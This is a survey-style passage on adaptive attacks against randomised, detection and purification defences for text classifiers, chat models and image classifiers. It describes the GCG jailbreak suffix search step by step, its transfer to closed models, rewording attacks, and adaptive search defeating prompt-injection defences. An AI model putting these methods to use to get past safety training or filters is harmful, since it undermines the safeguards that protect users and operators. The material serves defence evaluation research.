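# Adaptive attacks on randomised, detection-based and purification defences for text models

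## Attacks on text models, three kinds of defence, and what makes an attack adaptive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model handle it wrongly. Researchers first studied these mostly in image classifiers, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Text models have the same weakness. Replacing one adjective with a near-synonym can flip a classifier's label for a film review, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may comply once the user appends twenty strange-looking word fragments.

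A developer can respond to attacks by retraining the model, often on examples of them. Other defences take less computation because they leave the model unchanged and work on its input. The defender randomly hides or changes some of the words, rejects text that looks suspicious, or rewrites the text before the model reads it. Much of the appeal of these defences is that they can be added to a model somebody else has trained. It is harder to say how well they work, because results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the experiment knew about the defence.

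### Word swaps against classifiers

A text classifier assigns text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. An attacker tries to alter a text so that the classifier gives the wrong label, while keeping the text's meaning the same to a person. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as two conditions, F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε. Here F is the classifier, X is the original text, X′ is the altered text, Sim measures how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed.

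An attacker could change "funny" to "laughable" in the sentence "The film was funny and I would watch it again", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. A person would still read the sentence as praise, though clumsy, but a classifier that relies heavily on that word may now label it negative. This sentence is invented, but *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports the same swap in a longer, warmly positive review. The swap changed a recurrent neural network's prediction from positive with 96.72% confidence to negative with 74.78% confidence.

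The attacker has to search for the right swap. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) gives each word its own set of permitted synonyms and lets the attacker replace K of the words with members of their sets. Even short texts have too many combinations to try them all. Five replaceable words with 50 synonyms each give 51⁵ versions, about 345 million, so practical attacks usually change one word at a time.

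TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is a score-based attack, meaning that the attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. The attacker first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting from the top of that ranking, the attacker collects up to 50 close synonyms for each word and discards those that have a different part of speech or bring the sentence's similarity to the original below a threshold. If any remaining candidates flip the label, the attacker uses the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and moves to the next word.

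PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, differs mainly in the ordering. It first picks the best synonym for every word, then ranks the words by the damage the synonym does, weighted by how much the classifier depends on the original word. Ren and colleagues also rule out misspellings, which other attacks use, because a spell checker would undo them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidates from BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, so that the replacements fit their context. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms ("hate" can replace "like" in "I like the film"), so Li and colleagues have to filter out antonyms when the task is sentiment classification.

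On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, all three attacks nearly destroy the classifier:

| Attack | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | convolutional network | 86.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| TextFooler | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

The PWWS row is not comparable with the others because its target is an older, weaker model. PWWS also did much less damage on news topics, where it left a similar network at 56.7% accuracy. When Ren and colleagues instead replaced words with random synonyms until the label changed, the same convolutional network kept 45.4% accuracy on IMDB, and the attack altered 22% of the words. Much of the attack's power therefore comes from its search, so a defence can look good merely by disrupting that search.

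Searching requires queries, meaning calls to the target model. TextFooler needed 1,134 per IMDB review on average and BERT-Attack 454. A decision-based attacker sees only the final label and so cannot rank words by importance. If the label is still "positive" after "funny" is deleted, the attacker can't tell whether the word mattered. One common workaround is to start with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then restore the original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong.

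### Suffixes and rewritten requests against chat models

With a chat model, the attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. The constraint on meaning no longer applies. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody checks these inputs by eye, so making the attack invisible has little value, and its length is limited only by how much text the model can take in.

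The standard automated attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the request as it stands and appends a suffix of 20 tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model processes text. The objective is indirect. Rather than specify a whole harmful answer, the attacker chooses a short opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it, and minimises the loss

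L = −log p(opening phrase | request + suffix),

on the expectation that a model that has begun to comply will carry on. The restatement matters. If the target were only the first word of agreement, the search could succeed with a suffix that makes the model drop the request and cheerfully do something else.

The search then runs as follows.

1. Start from a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there. Keep the 256 most promising tokens per position, 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible replacements in all.
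3. Draw 512 of these at random, and run the model on each one to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps.

GCG makes 256,000 exact checks to find one suffix for one model. It is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Its only real change from an older method, AutoPrompt, is that it considers all 20 positions at each step, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand. With the same number of checks, Zou and colleagues got the open model Vicuna-7B to output an exact target string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. Later refinements such as I²-GCG speed up the same search.

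A single suffix can also work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests, and it succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84 of 100 for Llama-2. Suffixes optimised on open models also transferred to closed models that the attacker could only query. When the attacker could try several suffixes per request, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

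The other route is to reword the request, which needs no gradients. One author took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) automate this in two ways. In one, a language model proposes new wordings and a genetic algorithm keeps the best. In the other, reinforcement learning trains the proposing model on its own successes. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

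### Three ways to defend the input

Randomised defences run the model on many randomly changed copies of the input and take a vote on the answer. Suppose an attacker has put the word "laughable" into "The film was laughable and I would watch it again", and the defender hides eight of the ten words at random in each copy. "Laughable" stays visible in only a fifth of the copies, so most votes are based on other words. The defence weakens as the attacker changes more words. With three swaps, at least one is visible in 53% of copies. The defence also makes the model less accurate on unaltered text, because two words out of ten often reveal little about the writer's opinion. Other versions replace words with random synonyms or, for chat models, scramble some characters of the prompt. The votes can sometimes be used to compute a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter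 the answer.

A detector accepts or rejects each input, and the main model answers the ones it accepts. In the same sentence, a detector might flag "laughable" because it is much rarer than "funny", or because replacing it with a more common synonym changes the label back to positive. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so the obvious signal for detecting them is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model. Detectors can miss attacks and can also reject genuine inputs. People do write "laughable" in genuine reviews, and a detector that rejects too many of those reviews is useless in practice.

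Purification rewrites or restores the input before passing it to the classifier. The defender could hide each word in turn and have a language model fill the gap, or ask a language model to paraphrase the whole sentence. The paraphrase of "The film was laughable and I would watch it again" may be "The film was hilarious and I'd happily see it again", which the classifier labels correctly. It may also be "The film was ridiculous", which loses the positive meaning and makes the attack succeed.

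The division into detection and preprocessing follows Jain and colleagues, who took it from the literature on image classifiers. Their third category, adversarial training, changes the model.

### Threat models, and static and adaptive attacks

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker can see, and how much computation the attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, internal states and gradients. A black-box attacker who receives output scores can use score-based search, while one who receives only the final text or label is limited to decision-based search.

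An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start. A static attack is either fixed in advance or optimised against the undefended model and then replayed on the defended one. An attack can be static even when the attacker has full access to the model. Against the detector that reacts to rare words, a static attacker replays "laughable" and gets caught, while an adaptive attacker restricts the list of synonyms to common words and searches again, perhaps finding a swap that flips the label just as well. Against a randomised defence, an adaptive attacker optimises against the average over the defence's random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT). Against a purifier that blocks gradients, the attacker replaces the purifier with a smooth approximation when computing them (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

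Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that reword or mark up the prompt so that a model ignores instructions planted in outside documents. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Across 12 defences of various kinds, their attacks exceeded 90% success against most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

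Papers on classifiers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attack. Papers on chat models report attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the unwanted output. For classifiers, the success rate is easy to calculate from the accuracy before and after the attack. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it succeeded on 85% of the reviews BERT had originally classified correctly.

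Whether an attack on a chat model has succeeded is a matter of judgement. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, counted any reply containing a listed toxic phrase as a success, including one in which Vicuna swore and immediately said it was kidding. Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, regard this as another source of error, because an attack may fool the judge along with the target, and a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge will score well almost automatically.

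### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose a defended classifier keeps 70% accuracy under some attack. Its accuracy against the best possible attacker cannot be higher, because the attack has already produced wrong labels on the other 30%. It may be far lower, because the attack tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted edits. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. A certificate gives a lower bound.

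Carlini and colleagues measured how loose the bound can be. They wanted to know whether the best text attacks of early 2023 mostly failed on chat models because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak, so they built test cases with a guaranteed solution. They took passages from Wikipedia and tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, looking for one that made the small model GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token. Then they tested whether published attacks could make it produce the same token. Brute force solves every case by construction, but ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

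They conjectured that a better search would break aligned text models, and GCG appeared the following month. The earlier attacks had made Vicuna produce toxic text at most 8% of the time, while GCG got it to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests. The tasks differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but GCG plainly showed that Vicuna, which had looked fairly safe in June, was not.

### How text differs from images

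Pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps and have a valid image at each one. Text is discrete, and Ren and colleagues note that a slightly changed word vector rarely corresponds to an actual word. Carlini and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison of the two. They attacked systems that accept images alongside text, including one built on Vicuna, to make the reply begin with chosen toxic words. Altering the image worked every time within 500 gradient steps, while altering 30 tokens of text with the methods available at the time mostly failed on Vicuna itself.

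GCG works around this difficulty but does not remove it. Its gradient describes an infinitesimal change in a token, but the edit replaces the whole token, so the estimate may be badly off. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs 512 exact checks at every step. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching over wordings directly. Rando and colleagues add that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, which was not the case for images.

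The other complication is that no numerical limit on word changes ensures that a text keeps its meaning. An image researcher can cap the change to each pixel at, say, 8/255 of the brightness range and be fairly confident that the picture still shows the same thing, but swapping one word can reverse a sentence. It is debatable whether even replacing "funny" with "laughable" preserves the meaning, and some of a word-swap attack's successes may be texts whose correct label has changed. With chat models, hardly any limit on the input makes sense, and papers that permit different inputs are difficult to compare.

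Researchers also disagree about how much computation to allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. In their experiments, they gave the attacker the same budget as Zou and colleagues, 513,000 model evaluations over two models, and they propose making such a budget part of the threat model. They consider a defence worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, and they regard white-box robustness as only an aspiration. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation, and would not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. The two positions address somewhat different questions. The computation an attack needs matters a good deal to an operator deciding whether to install a filter. But a failed attack on a fixed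 budget is weak evidence that no adversarial inputs can get past the defence, and it is weaker for text than for images, where the search takes little computation and works well.

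## How similar defences for image classifiers were broken

Image classifiers had input defences of the same three kinds, and attackers have had longer to work on them. Three papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, together broke or substantially weakened 30 published defences. Most of the experiments use the standard datasets MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). They usually limit how much the attacker can change each pixel, often to 8/255, or how far the whole image can be from the original.

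The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · normalise(∇L(x_i, y))).

L is a loss that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label y, and α is the step size. Each step changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and Proj then brings the result back within the permitted distance. PGD works very well on undefended classifiers. Against a defended one, it can fail because L no longer matches the attacker's goal, or because the gradient is missing or misleading. Most of the 30 breaks involved fixing one of these two problems.

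### Detectors and the joint loss

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors that other researchers had published over the previous year. They tried three kinds of attacker: one who does not know that there is a detector, one who knows the detector and its weights, and one who knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have its weights. Their starting point was an attack that minimises

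‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where x′ is the altered image, ℓ falls as the classifier's score for the attacker's chosen label overtakes the other scores, and c sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original.

Several of the detectors were neural networks that had learned to tell adversarial images from natural ones. On MNIST, one of them caught 98% of the images that a static attacker had made against the bare classifier. For an attacker who knew about it, Carlini and Wagner folded the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class:

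G(x)_i = Z(x)_i for the N ordinary classes, and
G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j.

Z holds the classifier's scores, and D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. The extra class has the highest score if D is positive, and otherwise the classifier's own top class does. An image that G places in the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the attacker can attack G like an ordinary classifier. The attack succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image was 2.31, up from 2.05 without the detector, and on CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

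For a detector that outputs a statistic, the attacker can add a penalty to the loss. One of the ten compared an image's representation inside the network with those of training images in the same class, and rejected it if the estimated density, KDE(x′), was too low. Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0)),

with ε set so that the penalty vanishes once the image is more typical than half of the training images. They first found an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. On MNIST this took an average distance of 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector had never worked, since 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

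A detector based on dropout was harder to beat. It switches off random units in the network, runs the image 30 times and flags it if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first attack used a joint function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of the images, which would have made it look moderately robust had they stopped there. They traced the failure to the disagreement score, which comes from probabilities and varies over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c suits it. They then drew K fixed versions of the random network and summed the ordinary loss over all of them, ℓ′(x′) = Σ_j ℓ_{Z_j}(x′), because an image that fools every version should not produce disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the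 only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One failed detector relied on the finding that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in their least important statistical components. This difference came from the borders of MNIST images, where nearly every pixel is exactly zero until an attack changes it. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Hiding the detector's weights did not help much either. Against one detector, an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than the same attack needed without the defence.

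### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can also hinder the attacker's search for adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for defences that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding or compression. It may change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Or it may vanish or explode because the defence runs a network many times in sequence. Adversarial images may still exist in all of these cases.

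Some signs that an attack has got stuck are visible in a defence's published results. Attacks that cannot see the gradient may do better than attacks that can, or a single large step may do better than many small ones. Accuracy may stay above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. Random sampling may find adversarial images that PGD misses.

To deal with a missing gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defender puts a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). Since g has to leave ordinary images recognisable, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as that of a function that does nothing:

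∇_x f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇_x f(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. The direction is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. When the preprocessor's output does not resemble its input, the attacker needs another smooth stand-in. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits (0.66 becomes 1111110000), and Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit's sudden jump with a ramp. They used the stand-in only in the backward pass. When they also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against this defence and failed completely against another, because it was then optimising against the stand-in instead of the real defence.

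Against random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed a year earlier. The attacker knows the distribution T from which the defender draws a random transformation t, but not the draw itself. The gradient of the average over T is the average of the gradients:

∇ E_{t∼T}[f(t(x))] = E_{t∼T}[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇ f(t_i(x)).

At each step the attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean.

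Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, leaving out those with a certificate and one that claimed only black-box security. The defences below all change the input. The figures are accuracy under attack and are not comparable across rows, because the datasets and permitted changes differ.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Technique |
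|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

Random resizing had been tested against an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns. Its creators had described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong on all ten random draws. The image transformations included dropping random pixels and restoring them, which is close to hiding words and having a language model fill the gaps. PixelDefend is a purifier that uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby, on the theory that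 adversarial images are improbable. Its creators thought that nobody could usefully differentiate through so long a computation, but BPDA does not need to.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, another purifier, against which the attack succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented without noting that one break was partial. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Laundering AI Authority* still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean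 inputs.

### Averaging when there is no gradient

EOT does not depend on gradients. An attacker who can only try edits and look at the answers faces the same difficulty with a random defence, and the cure is the same. Suppose there are two candidate edits. Edit A fools the defended model on 30% of its random draws and edit B on 60%. If the attacker tries each edit once, there are three outcomes:

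- A succeeds and B fails, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The attacker picks A, the worse edit.
- Both succeed (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18) or both fail (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28). The attacker has to guess, and picks A half the time, which adds 0.23.
- B succeeds and A fails, with probability 0.42, and the attacker picks B.

The attacker therefore picks the worse edit, A, with probability 0.35. With 20 draws for each edit, A succeeds about 6 times and B about 12, and the probability of picking A falls to about 0.02.

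Finding the best edit gets harder as the number of candidates grows. If 49 edits each work on 30% of draws and a fiftieth works on 60%, a single trial of each identifies the best edit only 4% of the time, since about 15 of the weak ones will also succeed by luck. Averaging 20 trials of each raises this to roughly two in three but takes 20 times as many queries. A search that makes hundreds of such choices, and keeps building on wrong ones, can easily fail on a model that is no more robust than before. Word-swap attacks on text classifiers have the same problem when a defender masks or replaces words at random.

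Attackers can also overcount their successes. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which defends images with a long random clean-up procedure, defines the defended classifier as an average over draws, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where T is the random clean-up. Attackers and defenders had typically approximated F with one draw or with about 10 to 30. If the defender really runs F, the attacker needs enough draws to estimate it well before calling an image adversarial, because some apparent successes will otherwise come from unlucky draws and will not recur. But computing anything close to F for each input is impractical for most defenders, and a defender who answers from a single draw is exposed to the same unlucky draws.

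### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose creators had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and still reduced the accuracy of every one, using existing techniques. The defences' creators had generally reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to attack their own.

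ME-Net is the clearest example because it closely resembles defences that had already been broken. It drops a large share of an image's pixels at random, estimates the missing ones from the rest, and classifies the result. The original evaluation used BPDA, which left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to 15%. Accuracy for a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to teach the model much.

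Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier directly, but could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. The classifier had trained on images with missing and restored pixels, and seems to have learned slightly more robust features from them. The random step appears to have contributed little at test time.

Mixup inference blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's scores over several blends. Its creators reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack that optimised several altered images separately and then averaged them. Averaging images that each fail to fool the classifier rarely produces one that does. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, so that each step followed the gradient of the averaged scores, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

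A detector called "The Odds are Odd" shows that averaging over the randomness is not always enough. It adds noise to an image and watches how far the classifier's scores shift. For a predicted class y and another class i, its test statistic is the sum of two terms:

s₁ = E[z(x + δ)_i − z(x + δ)_y], which is large if noise tends to change the prediction, and
s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)_i, which is large if the classifier is very confident without noise.

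Here z holds the classifier's scores and δ is the noise. The detector rejects an image when the sum is too large. Attacks that make the smallest possible change leave the image near the boundary between two classes, so s₁ is large. PGD drives the confidence as high as it can, so s₂ is large. The defence's original evaluation also combined PGD with EOT, which reduces s₁ but not s₂, and the reported detection rate was 71.4%.

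Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective to minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², where x_t is a natural image of another class, so that the altered image would get the same scores as the natural one. The altered image then has ordinary confidence, and the detector has little to detect because its statistic depends only on scores. The classifier misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. When they applied EOT to this objective, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects genuine images.

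The same matching trick beat a second detector. A third looked good enough that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive. Its creators had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of every wrong class at once, though an attacker needs to raise only one. Attacking each wrong class separately reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, both with 5% of genuine images rejected. This defence was built from adversarially trained models and was the least completely broken of the thirteen.

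Sometimes the original test had stopped too early. For one ensemble of networks, the reported 48% accuracy fell to 26% with a step size three times larger, to 10% with 250 steps instead of 10, to 7% when the attack was repeated from different starting points, and to 0% with a second kind of attack. The only defence in the set that was not for images checked whether a speech recogniser's transcript of part of a recording matched the corresponding part of the full transcript. An attack that optimised both transcripts at once always beat it. The median change to the audio was 46 units, compared with 41 without the defence.

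Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. That limits what a defender can learn from a standard test suite, and is a reason to be suspicious of any defence that only its creators have attacked.

### Randomness and invariance

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) gives a more general reason to expect little from random preprocessing. A random transformation t damages the input, so the classifier f makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Defenders usually compensate by training f on transformed images until it is invariant, meaning that f(t(x)) ≈ f(x) for nearly every t. But then the defended model is nearly the same function as f without the defence. An image that fools f will usually still fool it after the transformation, and the gradient from one draw is a good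 guide to the gradient from any other, so the attacker may not even need EOT.

If the model is not invariant to the randomness, the randomness may disrupt an attack, but it also disrupts ordinary classification, so the defender trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. The training can still help, since ME-Net's classifier gained some robustness from it even without the random step, which added little more.

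The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), proposed in 2019, took three years to break, much longer than the defences of 2018. BaRT applies several transformations from a large collection, in random order and with random settings. Many of them are hard to differentiate, so the attacker needs a good differentiable approximation of each, and the gradients vary so much between random draws that averaging a few is not enough. The BPDA attack in the original evaluation was too weak to give much evidence either way about BaRT's robustness. BaRT appeared robust for so long mostly because its long chain of random steps made it laborious to test.

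### Diffusion purification

Purification returned with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds enough random noise to the incoming image to mask an adversarial change, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, higher than adversarial training achieved at the time.

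DiffPure comes close to combining all three kinds of obfuscated gradient. It is random and very deep, and computing an exact gradient requires storing the intermediate results of dozens of denoising steps, which is usually more than a graphics card can hold. Lee and Kim point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that most researchers working on such purifiers therefore used BPDA and considered it the strongest white-box attack. They found that PGD, averaged over random draws and using a good approximation to the full gradient, was a stronger test than either BPDA or AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks, and that earlier robustness figures for DiffPure had been too high.

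Two later papers improved the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the computation into segments to save memory, and adds a loss that pushes both the intermediate and final images away from a faithful reconstruction. The loss works best when applied at steps spread evenly through the process. The attack beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) argued that the existing tests of DiffPure were still insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results when needed, and uses many PGD steps and EOT draws. The paper reports 45.83% robust accuracy and 90.49% clean accuracy for a diffusion purifier with 100 denoising steps. The robust accuracy is well below DiffPure's original 70%, but far above the 0% results of 2018.

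Kassis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) attributed much of the remaining robustness to two faults in testing. Earlier implementations had computed inaccurate gradients, and most evaluations had purified each adversarial image only once. Because the defence is random, an attacker who fails may succeed by submitting the same image again. An image that gets past the purifier one time in ten has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting past at least once in 20 submissions. Tramèr and colleagues had found a similar problem in one of the thirteen defences they tested, which misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time on repeated runs. When evaluations allowed resubmission, the purifiers' accuracy collapsed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some accuracy, until an attack with a different kind of perturbation defeated the vote too.

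That result came about three years after DiffPure's first figures, roughly the same interval as for BaRT. In both cases a proper attack took a lot of computation, and the defence's published accuracy fell as people used more of it. Athalye and colleagues argued that a defence is not more robust merely because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, though a defender might reasonably value the extra computation an attacker needs.

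### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, given unlimited computation, a defence that can reject suspicious inputs withstands changes at most twice as large as the best defence that must classify every input. He illustrates this with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A correctly classifies 90% of images under any change within 4/255. Defence B has a detector, and for 90% of images it either correctly classifies or rejects every version an attacker can produce within 8/255. Most experts would doubt A, because the best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79% at 4/255. Few would doubt B, although anyone who had B could use it to build A, given unlimited computation.

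Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε. Tramèr builds a classifier that handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

This classifier is robust to changes of size ε/2. Let x be the original image, which the attacker has moved by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another accepted input x′ first, x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any input it accepts there gets the correct label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect α errors can correct α/2 of them.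 Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector may reject more clean inputs.

The proof has three premises. First, the measure of change must be a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The size of a patch pasted onto an image, for example, fails this condition. Second, the detector must accept and correctly classify the original input, which excludes a detector that rejects everything. Third, the detector must be robust to every change within ε, whereas most detection papers test a list of attacks.

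Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. Another claimed robustness on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. The likelier explanation is that the attacks in those papers were weak, since nobody had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Later attacks broke several of the detectors.

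The weak point is step 2, because searching every input near x̂ is infeasible for a neural network. The construction therefore gives a classifier that nobody can run, and strictly, the theorem does not rule out a practical detector that is much better than any practical classifier. Tramèr's scepticism also depends on the claim that unlimited computation at test time would not make classifiers much more robust. His evidence is that current methods seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but that robustness does not generalise to new ones. He acknowledges that nobody knows for sure whether the claim is true. The certified defences he looked at fit the predicted factor of two, with 39% certified accuracy for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. He gives this comparison less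 weight because computation clearly helps with certificates.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. "The Odds are Odd" was one of the two detectors that passed, because its reported results implied a classifier with at least 66% accuracy, below the 79% already available. But the matching attack had already brought its detection rate to zero.

The theorem holds for any distance metric, including the number of changed words in a text. A detector robust to four word swaps would give a classifier robust to two, as long as a synonym of a permitted synonym is also permitted. This condition may fail. "Laughable" is close to "funny" and "ridiculous" is close to "laughable", but a film review that swaps "funny" for "ridiculous" is no longer praise. It is unclear what ε would mean for chatbots, where hardly any limit on the input makes sense.

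## Detecting adversarial word substitutions

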